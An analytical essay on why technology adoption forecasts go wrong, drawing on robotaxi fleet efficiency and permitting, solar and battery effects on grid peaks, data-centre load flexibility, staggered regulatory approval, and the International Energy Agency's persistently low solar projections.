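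The latest empty share may also be temporary. Hubbard suggests three causes, and the filing can't separate them:

- Waymo kept adding cars through a weak July and August, so the fleet may have grown faster than demand.
- It was preparing to open new areas. CPUC (2026), a letter from California's utilities commission dated August 14, deals with Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. The area it reports on grew from five counties to 18.
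- Its cars regained access to freeways only gradually after the pause earlier in the year, and may have been badly placed in the meantime.

Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter, which fits all three explanations. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) uses the company's state filings to examine whether more trips and a larger service area had made the fleet more efficient. According to MIT News, 46% of Waymo's California miles between August 2023 and December 2025 had no passenger. The third quarter of 2026 was therefore close to the service's average, and the spring was unusually good.

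Simulations suggest that a mature service could do better. Ayebare, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Feast or Famine*, modelled shared robotaxis in the Dallas–Fort Worth area on ten days and found that 21–26% of miles were empty. They caution that their assumptions may be too optimistic for the near term. Even 25% would be well above the range RethinkX cited, though it would make a passenger mile only 20% more expensive than 10% would.

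### Solar power and the evening peak

The timing of demand matters even more for electricity, because a grid must match supply and demand at every moment. Solar panels produce the most around midday, but in many places demand peaks later. The table shows how much demand other power plants must meet, in gigawatts (GW), on a simplified summer day when panels run at 80% of capacity at 1 p.m., 40% at 5 p.m. and zero at 8 p.m.

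| Solar capacity | 1 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 8 p.m. | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 72 | 66 | 72 |
| 10 GW | 57 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| 20 GW | 49 | 64 | 66 | 66 |
| 40 GW | 33 | 56 | 66 | 66 |

The first 10 GW of solar panels reduces the peak by 4 GW, so the grid needs fewer other power plants. The next 10 GW reduces it by only 2 GW, because the peak has moved to the evening. Another 20 GW doesn't reduce it at all.

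The energy from each new solar panel is also worth less, because all panels in a region produce at about the same time. Early panels replace electricity from expensive plants. As more are added, they push those plants out of the midday market, and the price falls to the cost of cheaper ones. On mild sunny days there may be more solar power than anyone can use, and operators have to switch some panels off. A forecaster who compares the average cost of solar with the average price of electricity will miss this decline in value.

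Batteries weaken the effect by moving midday power to the evening. In the 40 GW case, 10 GW of batteries could lower the 8 p.m. figure from 66 GW to 56 GW, the same as at 5 p.m. Charging them also raises the midday price by adding demand. California has gone furthest among US states in using batteries this way. Its battery capacity grew from less than 1 GW in 2019 to more than 15 GW in 2025, compared with a record peak on its main grid of about 52 GW. By 2026, solar could therefore help meet the evening peak there, though it still could not on grids with few batteries.

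Batteries have diminishing returns too. Most large ones can run at full power for about four hours. The first few only have to cover the sharpest part of the evening peak, but this leaves a flatter, longer peak, so the next ones must discharge for longer to reduce it further. A battery that shifts power by a few hours also does little to meet demand during a cloudy week in winter.

Grid planners have had to change their forecasts as a result. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman et al., 2025) explains that long-term forecasts traditionally estimated the year's total energy and its peak demand. It recommends forecasting each of the year's 8,760 hours, because solar panels, batteries and electric cars change when people draw power from the grid as well as how much they use. Large new users such as data centres add to the need for detail.

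### Data centres at the grid's peak hour

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. If it runs at full power during the grid's busiest hour, the grid may need another gigawatt of power plants and perhaps new power lines. If it instead stops drawing power during the 20 busiest hours, its yearly use falls by only about 0.2%, but the grid may need no new plants for it. Yearly consumption is therefore a poor measure of how much AI computing a grid can support.

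Most grids have room outside the peak. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, looked at 22 grid regions that serve 95% of US peak demand. Average demand in a region was typically 53% of its peak. The researchers asked how much constant new load each region could take if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest seasonal peak between 2016 and 2024. For a new load L, the share of its electricity that it would have to give up is:

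Share cut = Σ max(0, D + L − P) / (8,760 × L)

D is existing demand in a given hour, P is the highest past peak for that season, and the sum runs over every hour of the year. Norris and colleagues calculated this share for each of the nine years, then found the largest L that kept the average within a chosen limit.

| Limit on electricity given up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
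|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The smallest of these additions equals about 10% of US peak demand and exceeds the 65 GW that data centres might add through 2029, according to the high forecast that the study quotes. Few of the cuts would be complete shutdowns, and in 88% of the affected hours at least half of the new load could keep running. A limit of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours a year at zero power, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours, so the average one removes about a quarter of the new load.

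These figures are an upper estimate in one important respect, because the study ignores transmission. A region may have enough power plants while the lines into a particular county are full. The study also ignores how quickly plants can start and change their output. But it leaves out the reserve capacity that grids keep above their past peaks, and counting that would increase the room for new load. Norris and colleagues warn against reading their results as the amount of load that grids could connect, or as a reason to stop building.

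It is more doubtful that data centres can cut back when asked. Norris and colleagues argue that AI training can wait a few hours but answering users' requests cannot. They cite an estimate that answering requests takes 60% of a model's yearly energy and training about 30%. In October 2026, Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* estimated that by 2030 about 3% of world data-centre capacity could shift work to other times or places. The energy think tank expects 87% of capacity to run cloud services, company software and AI responses that users need at once. In seven of the nine markets it examined, shifting work could reduce peak demand by less than 0.6%.

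The two studies can be reconciled because they measure different things. Ember's 3% covers only moving computing, while Norris and colleagues count any reduction in what a data centre takes from the grid, including a switch to its own batteries or generators. Ember also sees more potential in on-site power than in moving computing. If both are right, US grids do have room, but developers will have to buy equipment to use most of it. They have a strong reason to do so where BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds grid limits delaying new connections. Running on batteries for a few dozen hours a year costs far less than leaving a finished data centre without power.

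Regulators have begun to reward this flexibility. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads* describes a December 2025 order to PJM, the largest US grid operator. The order covers data centres and other large users located beside power plants. Those that accept interruptible service will pay no charge for generating capacity, because PJM does not have to plan capacity to serve them. A later report from Duke's Nicholas Institute estimates that flexible demand could save tens of billions of dollars over a decade, but describes its results as illustrative.

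Data centres have seldom taken part in such schemes. Norris and colleagues blame contracts that promise customers uninterrupted service, and payments too small to justify the risk. Interest is growing, and in September 2026 Google, Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI formed an alliance to promote data centres that adjust their power use to grid conditions (Hale, 2026, *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers*). Faster connection would probably persuade more developers to take part than lower charges would. According to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*, the federal energy regulator told grid operators in June 2026 to accommodate large users that cut back at peak times or locate beside power plants, but it declined to set a deadline for connecting them.

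## Regulation and liability: approval one place at a time

A robotaxi company with enough cars for the busiest hour still needs permission to run them. Rules can change an adoption curve in four ways. A slow review delays the start, which moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. A limit on the number of vehicles or users makes the curve level off early. Separate decisions by states or cities spread the start over many years. Regulators can also ask for evidence that takes time to produce no matter how much a company spends, such as data on patients' health a year after treatment.

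### The arithmetic of staggered approval

Suppose a country has ten equal jurisdictions, and each takes four years to go from approval to full adoption. If all ten approve at once, the country finishes in four years. If one approves each year, the tenth approves nine years after the first, and the country finishes in year 13. For n jurisdictions, with g years between approvals and d years from approval to full adoption:

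Total time = (n − 1) × g + d

The table assumes that adoption within each jurisdiction grows by the same amount every year.

| Years since first approval | National adoption if all approve at once | National adoption if one approves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 7 | 100% | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | 85% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Faster adoption within each jurisdiction helps less than faster approvals. Cutting the adoption time in each jurisdiction from four years to two would complete national adoption in year 11 instead of year 13, while two approvals a year would complete it in year 8. A forecaster who sees only the national total could easily blame the slow growth on hesitant customers rather than slow approvals.

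Real jurisdictions differ in size and don't approve at regular intervals. A more general formula is:

A(t) = Σ wᵢ × F(t − Tᵢ)

A is national adoption at time t, wᵢ is jurisdiction i's share of the market, Tᵢ is the date it approves, and F is the adoption curve after approval, and is zero before it. A jurisdiction that never approves lowers the ceiling on national adoption by its market share. New York State and Massachusetts, which both keep driverless taxis out, have about 8% of the US population. Even if both refused permanently, that would explain very little of the gap between Waymo's 0.005% of passenger miles and the 95% that RethinkX forecast.

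The approval dates also depend on each other. States may approve sooner if the technology has a good record in another state, and a bad crash can delay approval in all of them.

### Federal vehicle standards

In the United States the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and states decide who may drive them on public roads. Carmakers certify their own cars against the federal standards. Many of these standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals may not comply. Its maker can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, which covers a limited number of vehicles.

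Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, obtained an exemption in July 2026. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, which would use up the exemption in three months. The cap probably doesn't limit Zoox yet, because its service is still small.

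Tesla didn't ask for an exemption for its Cybercab, whose driverless version also has no steering wheel. It certified up to 1,000 of the cars itself and is now under federal investigation (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Self-certifying let Tesla start earlier, but it may have to withdraw the cars later. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so the limit on exemptions can't explain the size of its fleet.

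### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive themselves. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge riders and requires a passenger safety plan. A company that wants to serve a new area has to go back to the DMV, and then to the CPUC if the change materially affects that plan.

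CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four applications for driverless service.

| Area | Waymo applied to the CPUC | CPUC approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
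| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The reviews did not get steadily faster with experience. In the latest one, staff asked Waymo in May for more detail on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during disruptions. Five months earlier, its cars had blocked San Francisco intersections during a power cut. Waymo caused part of the delay by waiting 68 days after the DMV's approval to apply to the CPUC. The previous two times, it had applied within nine days.

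The August approval covers 18 counties and adds Sacramento and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. Hubbard found that Waymo's rides in the state fell by 3% that quarter, but the approval came halfway through the quarter and could have had little effect on that figure. Curry (2026) explains in *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* that Waymo also has to set up depots and chargers before it can serve the new areas.

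San Diego is the clearest case of a permit delaying a service. In late 2025, Waymo planned to carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News. The approval it needed came in mid-August, so the permit delayed the launch by some weeks at most, and only if the depots were ready.

### What cities can block

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) refused to give cities a veto over robotaxis because that would create a patchwork of local rules. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's latest application, arguing that stopped cars could block trolley tracks and that the service would harm taxi businesses. CPUC staff ruled that these were policy questions, which they could not reopen when reviewing a single application. In September, San Diego's city council passed a resolution asking for local control, according to The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council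 Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Cities control land use. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* describes how San Francisco's supervisors unanimously rejected a 44-space parking garage on land Waymo owned. A retired member of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, had argued that Waymo might later use the site for automated deliveries. Waymo said the garage was only for its employees' cars. The decision had little effect on the service, but a robotaxi fleet needs depots, and a hostile city could refuse permits for them too.

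Some cities outside California are considering direct limits on robotaxis. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reports that the city's councillors have discussed caps on fleet size and limits on where the cars may go. In Minneapolis, the council voted to require a human monitor in every driverless car. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override him in a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Requiring a monitor would still allow robotaxis but would remove the saving on drivers' pay that makes them attractive as a business.

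### Liability after a crash

When a human driver causes a crash, injured people usually claim against the driver and the driver's insurer. A robotaxi has no driver, so they claim against the company that operates or built it. They may have to show that its software was defective, which can require expensive expert evidence. California requires robotaxi companies to insure their cars as a condition of their permit.

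The cost of ordinary crashes looks manageable. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, and Hubbard notes that the count includes even minor contact. If Waymo paid an average of $10,000 per collision, the cost would be 6 cents a mile. A rare, serious crash is a greater threat because it can take a whole fleet off the road. Cruise's entire service stopped after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A forecaster who adds the average claim to the cost per mile will miss this risk.

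### New York and Boston

New York City has no robotaxi service. In 2025 the city and state allowed Waymo to test its cars with a person behind the wheel. The pilot had eight cars, and the city let it expire on March 31, 2026, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing commercial services elsewhere in the state but withdrew the plan in February. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, says the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions blocked Waymo.

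Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that Waymo had submitted 10 reports to the city and met its transport officials more than 20 times. In September, a new Waymo-backed group that includes several former officials began campaigning to legalise self-driving cars, according to Jefferson (2026) in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*.

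Tesla has put Cybercabs on New York's streets without a permit. These cars have a steering wheel and a driver who must stay alert, so the city classes their software as driver assistance. Khalifeh compares this with Uber, which registered tens of thousands of cars under the city's existing rules for black cars. When the city council considered a limit in 2015, Uber mobilised its riders against it, and the limit did not pass. Tesla would have to remove the driver to gain Waymo's economic advantage, and it would then need a permit.

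In 2026, Massachusetts officials considered legalising driverless services but backed down. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, discussed the idea with labour leaders in April and May. They told him it would threaten union jobs and could spread to trucking and public transport. Bennett (2026) reports in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* that the governor's economic development bill then left out legalisation, and neither chamber of the legislature added it.

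The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in Massachusetts, was among the opponents of a state permit for driverless cars. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the union with the state's decision to drop the permit. No official has publicly confirmed that the unions were the reason, but the timing makes it likely.

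In March legislators shelved a House bill the unions wanted, which would have required a human back-up driver, according to MASSterList. But the state has no law permitting driverless services, so opponents only have to stop one from passing. Boston councillors have also proposed an ordinance, described in Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). It would keep self-driving cars out until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in each car.

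Public opinion may make these refusals last. In a March poll of 500 Massachusetts voters, three quarters opposed driverless cars. A coalition of unions paid for the poll, and Waymo replied that opinion reverses once people can ride in the cars. If Waymo is right, voters in a state that keeps the cars out will have little reason to change their minds.

### Forecasts that start at approval

RethinkX counted its ten years from regulatory approval. A forecast like this doesn't include an approval date, so it can't give people planning roads or factories the calendar date they need. It also treats approval as a single event. If ten equal jurisdictions gave approval one year apart and each took ten years to reach the forecast share, the country would reach it 19 years after the first approval.

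Adoption can affect approval, but such a forecast also assumes that approval comes first. In 2016 the start-up NuTonomy wanted to test self-driving cars in Boston. Matthew Wansley, its general counsel at the time, told Understanding AI that the city and state governments were open to the technology. The fleet was too small to attract much attention from activists. By 2025 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in five cities, and drivers had a concrete reason to organise against them.

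Forecasters can avoid these problems by estimating an approval date for each large jurisdiction and the probability that it never approves. Those estimates will be rough, but readers can see and dispute them.

### AI products that need approval

Utah allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Under the terms reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

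These thresholds depend on the number of patients, so a popular service could pass them within weeks. Even if none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (3 ÷ 500) at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs with dangerous side effects. Utah has about 1% of the US population, and other states would have to make their own decisions.

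A new drug takes longer because researchers have to follow patients over time. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 at the earliest.

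Better AI does little to shorten drug testing and approval. Suppose discovery takes four years and testing and approval take seven. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 11 years to eight. But companies can test many drugs at once, so long trials delay each drug without necessarily limiting how many reach patients each year.

Authorities can also restrict a technology that people already use. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Classroom adoption can therefore fall after rising, which an S-curve can't represent. The bans may have less effect on students' use at home.

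The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained 12 to 16 months. They still have to prepare, so some cautious buyers may wait anyway.

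Many uses of AI need no approval. A software company can give its programmers an AI coding tool on the day it comes out, and an office worker can use a chatbot to draft a report. Forecasters who apply the timetable of drug trials or robotaxis to these uses will predict adoption that is much too slow.

### Whether regulation caused the delay

Regulation can delay a technology that is ready or hold back one that hasn't been shown to be safe. Before 2020 no company ran a driverless taxi service, so permits could not have been the main obstacle. The evidence on safety has since become much stronger. Researchers at Hunter College first reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the study after Waymo pointed out errors. Their corrected version found 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Nessen, 2026, *War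 over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Waymo has driven almost all its miles in other cities, so its record in New York could be different.

Deaths are harder to study because they are rare. US drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal accident. At its recent pace in California alone, Waymo would cover that distance in just under two years. The eight cars in New York's pilot would need more than 600 years, even if each drove 50,000 miles a year. A small local pilot can reveal problems with snow or narrow streets, but a city that wants proof that the cars have fewer fatal accidents has to accept evidence from elsewhere.

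Boston's proposed ordinance calls for a study of drivers' jobs and would require a human operator whatever that study found. A better crash record would not remove that requirement, so the ordinance is not mainly a response to missing safety evidence. Some of the people involved do worry about safety. Massachusetts representative Jessica Giannino, who introduced the back-up driver bill, says Boston's roads are different and wants more testing. Waymo (2026) was still checking its latest system in snowy cities when it returned to Boston in February, so approval then might not have led to a driverless service immediately.

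Strict rules seem to matter less than outright refusal to allow robotaxis. Among the states that allow them, Texas, Georgia and Arizona have looser rules than California, yet Waymo has more cars in San Francisco and in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, Austin or Atlanta. A demanding permit system can therefore coexist with the largest fleets, though this doesn't show that strict rules help, since Waymo is a Californian company and San Francisco is an unusually good market.

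Rules can also change quickly when governments fear falling behind. NHTSA is preparing to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and Funk quotes the agency's head as saying its approach will keep the United States ahead in the technology. The European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act in November 2025, and the postponement became law eight months later.

Political changes can tighten rules just as fast. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill. Both governors leave office in January 2027, and their successors may be more willing to sign such bills.

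## Solar forecasts: limits that were assumed and did not hold

Many robotaxi forecasts were too optimistic because they left out limits. Solar forecasters made the opposite mistake for about twenty years, repeatedly assuming that growth was about to stop. The best-documented case is the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

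### What the agency projected

The most important figure in a solar forecast is yearly additions, the capacity of all the panels installed in a year. Total capacity keeps rising even when additions are flat, so a chart of the total can hide a forecast of no market growth.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted actual additions against the agency's projections. 24/7 Wall St. (2017) reports that his graph covered 13 editions of the Outlook. Actual additions rise steeply, while each projection starts from the latest data and stays nearly flat. Hoekstra wrote that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

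The table compares projections from four editions with later events. ScienceAlert reported the 2015 projection, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the 2018 projection, and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reported the 2025 projection. The 2022 projection and the 2024 total come from a pv magazine article by researchers at LUT University in Finland.

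| Edition | Projected solar additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 50 GW a year from 2016, then a decline | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018, main scenario | Decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2025, current-policies scenario | Average of about 540 GW a year to 2035 | Too early to judge |

The agency's own figure for 2024 is closer to 540 GW, probably because some analysts count the panels' capacity and others count the power a site can deliver. Either figure is about six times the 2018 projection for 2035.

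The net-zero scenario in the 2022 row describes what the world would have to build to limit warming to 1.5°C. The world was not following that path, yet by 2024 it was already installing solar at 90% of the scenario's peak annual rate.

The agency's forecasts for total renewable capacity and solar generation were also too low. The 2015 edition forecast that annual additions of renewable capacity would stay at 144 GW until 2040, according to pv magazine (2015), but the world added 153 GW that year. WRI, an environmental research group, notes that in 2012 the agency expected solar to generate 550 terawatt-hours in 2030. Solar passed that figure by 2018.

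The LUT article summarises a peer-reviewed 2025 study in which Gabriel Lopez and colleagues compared the Outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 with actual outcomes. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its solar projections were far too low. LUT's researchers are not neutral, as they have long argued for energy systems based mostly on solar. But Pielke, who analyses the same data independently in *Hits and Misses*, agrees that solar grew far faster than in even the agency's goal-driven scenarios.

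### Why the projections stayed flat

Part of the error came from old prices. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians, pointed out that solar projects already cost as little as the agency assumed they would between 2025 and 2040 (pv magazine (2015)). A year later, the energy finance analyst Tim Buckley criticised the agency for expecting costs to fall by 4% a year, when he expected 5–10%. Even his forecast may have been too cautious, since the agency later reported that costs had fallen by about two thirds in five years, or roughly 20% a year. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, adds that modellers were too optimistic about the costs of rival technologies.

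The main scenarios were also tied to existing policy. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey checked Hoekstra's graph by comparing three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions. The one in the graph assumed more or less constant policy. Assuming stronger policies roughly doubled the projected yearly additions by 2040. From this, Koomey concludes that the agency treated policy as the main and perhaps the only cause of growth. He finds this inconsistent, because policies that had produced ten years of growth should have produced more if governments kept them.

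Governments also raised their targets as solar became cheaper. In 2008, China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW, according to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*. A scenario that holds policy constant leaves out this response.

Koomey suspects that the agency's model may also have limited how much solar and wind a grid could take. In 1999 he and his colleagues examined the US government's main energy model and, as he recalls, found three layers of arbitrary limits on wind power. These kept wind out even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. The belief behind such limits was common. Lafond and colleagues noted that experts, academics and industry analysts generally expected solar to slow down because its output is intermittent and power is hard to store.

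Some of these concerns were sound but premature. The agency argued that solar would eventually become less competitive as its midday value fell, and gave India as an example. But in the agency's own projection this happened only after 2030, when solar passed 10% of India's electricity supply, so it was a poor reason to expect flat additions from 2018.

The most serious omission was probably the feedback between deployment and cost. Creutzig reports that solar panels became about 23% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity. Lower costs attract more buyers, and their purchases lower costs again. Koomey points out that costs should keep falling even if additions stay near 100 GW a year. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017, so twenty such years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings, and costs would fall by about half (0.77^2.6 = 0.51).

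A small model shows how much the loop matters. Suppose yearly additions, a, rise by about ε% when cost falls by 1%. Combining this with the learning curve, in which c is unit cost and z is cumulative production, gives:

a = a₀ × (c / c₀)^(−ε) = a₀ × (z / z₀)^(αε)

The table starts in 2017 with additions of 100 GW a year and a total of 400 GW. A 23% learning rate makes α about 0.38.

| Rise in yearly additions when cost falls by 1% | Additions in 2024 |
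|---|---|
| None | 100 GW |
| 1% | 156 GW |
| 2% | 300 GW |
| 3% | 950 GW |

Additions stay flat only if buyers ignore price, or if some other limit tightens exactly as fast as costs fall. The actual 593 GW lies between the last two rows, though stronger policies also contributed. A forecaster who included the loop would not have predicted flat additions, but would still have had a very wide range of estimates.

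### The agency's reply

The International Energy Agency says that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its *World Energy Outlook 2023* explores several futures instead of presenting a single view, and bases its Stated Policies Scenario on the latest policy settings. If governments then change their policies, a different outcome doesn't show that the scenario was wrong. Pielke accepts the distinction between scenarios and forecasts but argues that scenarios must still be plausible to be useful.

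This defence does not cover the agency's other yearly report, which looks about five years ahead and which the agency does call a forecast. In *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, Simon Evans (2016) found that these forecasts were also flat. After the world added a record 153 GW of renewables in 2015, the agency forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. In its faster case, the world would add 29% more capacity over the period. By 2020 yearly additions had reached 280 GW.

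The agency also argued directly against extending the trend. After the 2018 Outlook, it calculated that growth of 27% a year would take solar additions past 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, beyond any previous level of construction. Additions did fall short at first, reaching roughly 140 GW in 2020. But growth of 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017 gives 517 GW for 2024, which was 13% too low. The agency's main scenario was more than 80% too low for that year.

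Creutzig and his colleagues found that the agency had predicted growth in total solar capacity of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, when the actual average was 38%. Over ten years, capacity grows 5.7-fold at 19% a year, a rate within the predicted range, and 25-fold at 38%. Hostility to solar can't fully explain the low forecasts, because Greenpeace, which campaigned for solar power, also made projections from 2007 to 2010 that were too low. It expected growth to slow to 24–32% a year.

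### Why supply kept up

In the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers ran short of the very pure silicon that panels need. Demand had outgrown the capacity of the plants that made it, which had mainly supplied the chip industry. The price rose from around $30 a kilogram in 2003 to more than $400 in 2008. A forecaster in 2006 could reasonably have called silicon the binding constraint.

The high price of silicon made new silicon plants very profitable, and companies could build one in two to three years. By the end of 2009, silicon cost well under $100 a kilogram. Panel makers also cut their silicon use from around 16 grams per watt in the mid-2000s to less than 3 grams today. Some buyers switched to panels made from other materials.

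In CleanTechnica's *CleanTech Constraints Are Real, But They Aren't Static*, the energy consultant Michael Barnard describes a general pattern in which a shortage raises prices, which attracts competitors and gives manufacturers a reason to redesign their products. The article is an opinion piece, but the history of silicon fits this pattern well.

How long a shortage lasts depends largely on lead time, which is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Suppose a shortage begins in the first year of a ten-year forecast. If new factories take two years to build, a forecaster who assumes the shortage will limit adoption throughout the forecast will be wrong for about eight of the ten years. If new supply takes twelve years, the same assumption will be right for the whole forecast.

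Solar panels also benefit from being small and nearly identical. At about 500 watts each, the 593 GW installed in 2024 came to roughly 1.2 billion panels. Manufacturers could copy a successful production line many times and test improvements on a few lines first. A nuclear reactor may produce a gigawatt by itself, take up to a decade to build, and need changes for each site, so its builders get far less practice.

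The agency made the opposite error with nuclear power. Pielke finds that nuclear generation has been below every one of the agency's goal-driven scenarios since 2010. Sven Teske's review of the Outlooks from 2000 to 2020, published by the University of Technology Sydney, found that they overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. Teske attributes this to a bias towards the existing fossil fuel industry. Greenpeace's errors suggest that unit size and construction speed also mattered, though politics and safety rules have also slowed nuclear power.

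Money does much less to ease some other limits. Barnard's examples include local opposition, slow permits and mineral processing concentrated in a few countries. Queues for grid connections also tend to shorten slowly. When silicon was scarce, buyers could pay more and suppliers would build another plant, but New Yorkers can't get a robotaxi by offering a higher fare, because the state has not legalised the service.

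### Estimating the ceiling from past adoption

Fitting an S-curve avoids judging each limit separately, but early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, from an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the size of this error. He generated artificial logistic curves with a known ceiling, added random noise, and fitted a new curve to only the early part of each. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of adoption.

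Wagenvoort fitted the same formula that had generated the data, but when the fit used only the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value. Estimates remained too low until somewhere between 30% and 40% of the curve was visible. With the first 5%, a more common fitting method gave a median of 70% of the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

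Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain why forecasters have underestimated renewable energy. The bias explains forecasts based on fitted curves better than it explains the Outlooks, which come from a model of the energy system.

Correcting the bias can lead to the opposite error. Wagenvoort developed a method that estimates how far a fit is likely to fall short and scales the ceiling up. For solar, it projects 9,035 GW of total capacity in 2030, compared with 1,852 GW in 2024. The world would have to install about 1,200 GW a year to reach that, twice the recent rate, so the projection now looks much too high. Wagenvoort warns that solar data are too noisy for the method to work well.

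A ceiling estimated after growth slows can still be too low. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) fitted curves to solar adoption in several countries and found that only Germany's growth had slowed enough for an adequate estimate of the ceiling. That estimate was 30% above the 2016 level of about 41 GW, or roughly 53 GW. Germany's capacity passed 100 GW in early 2025.

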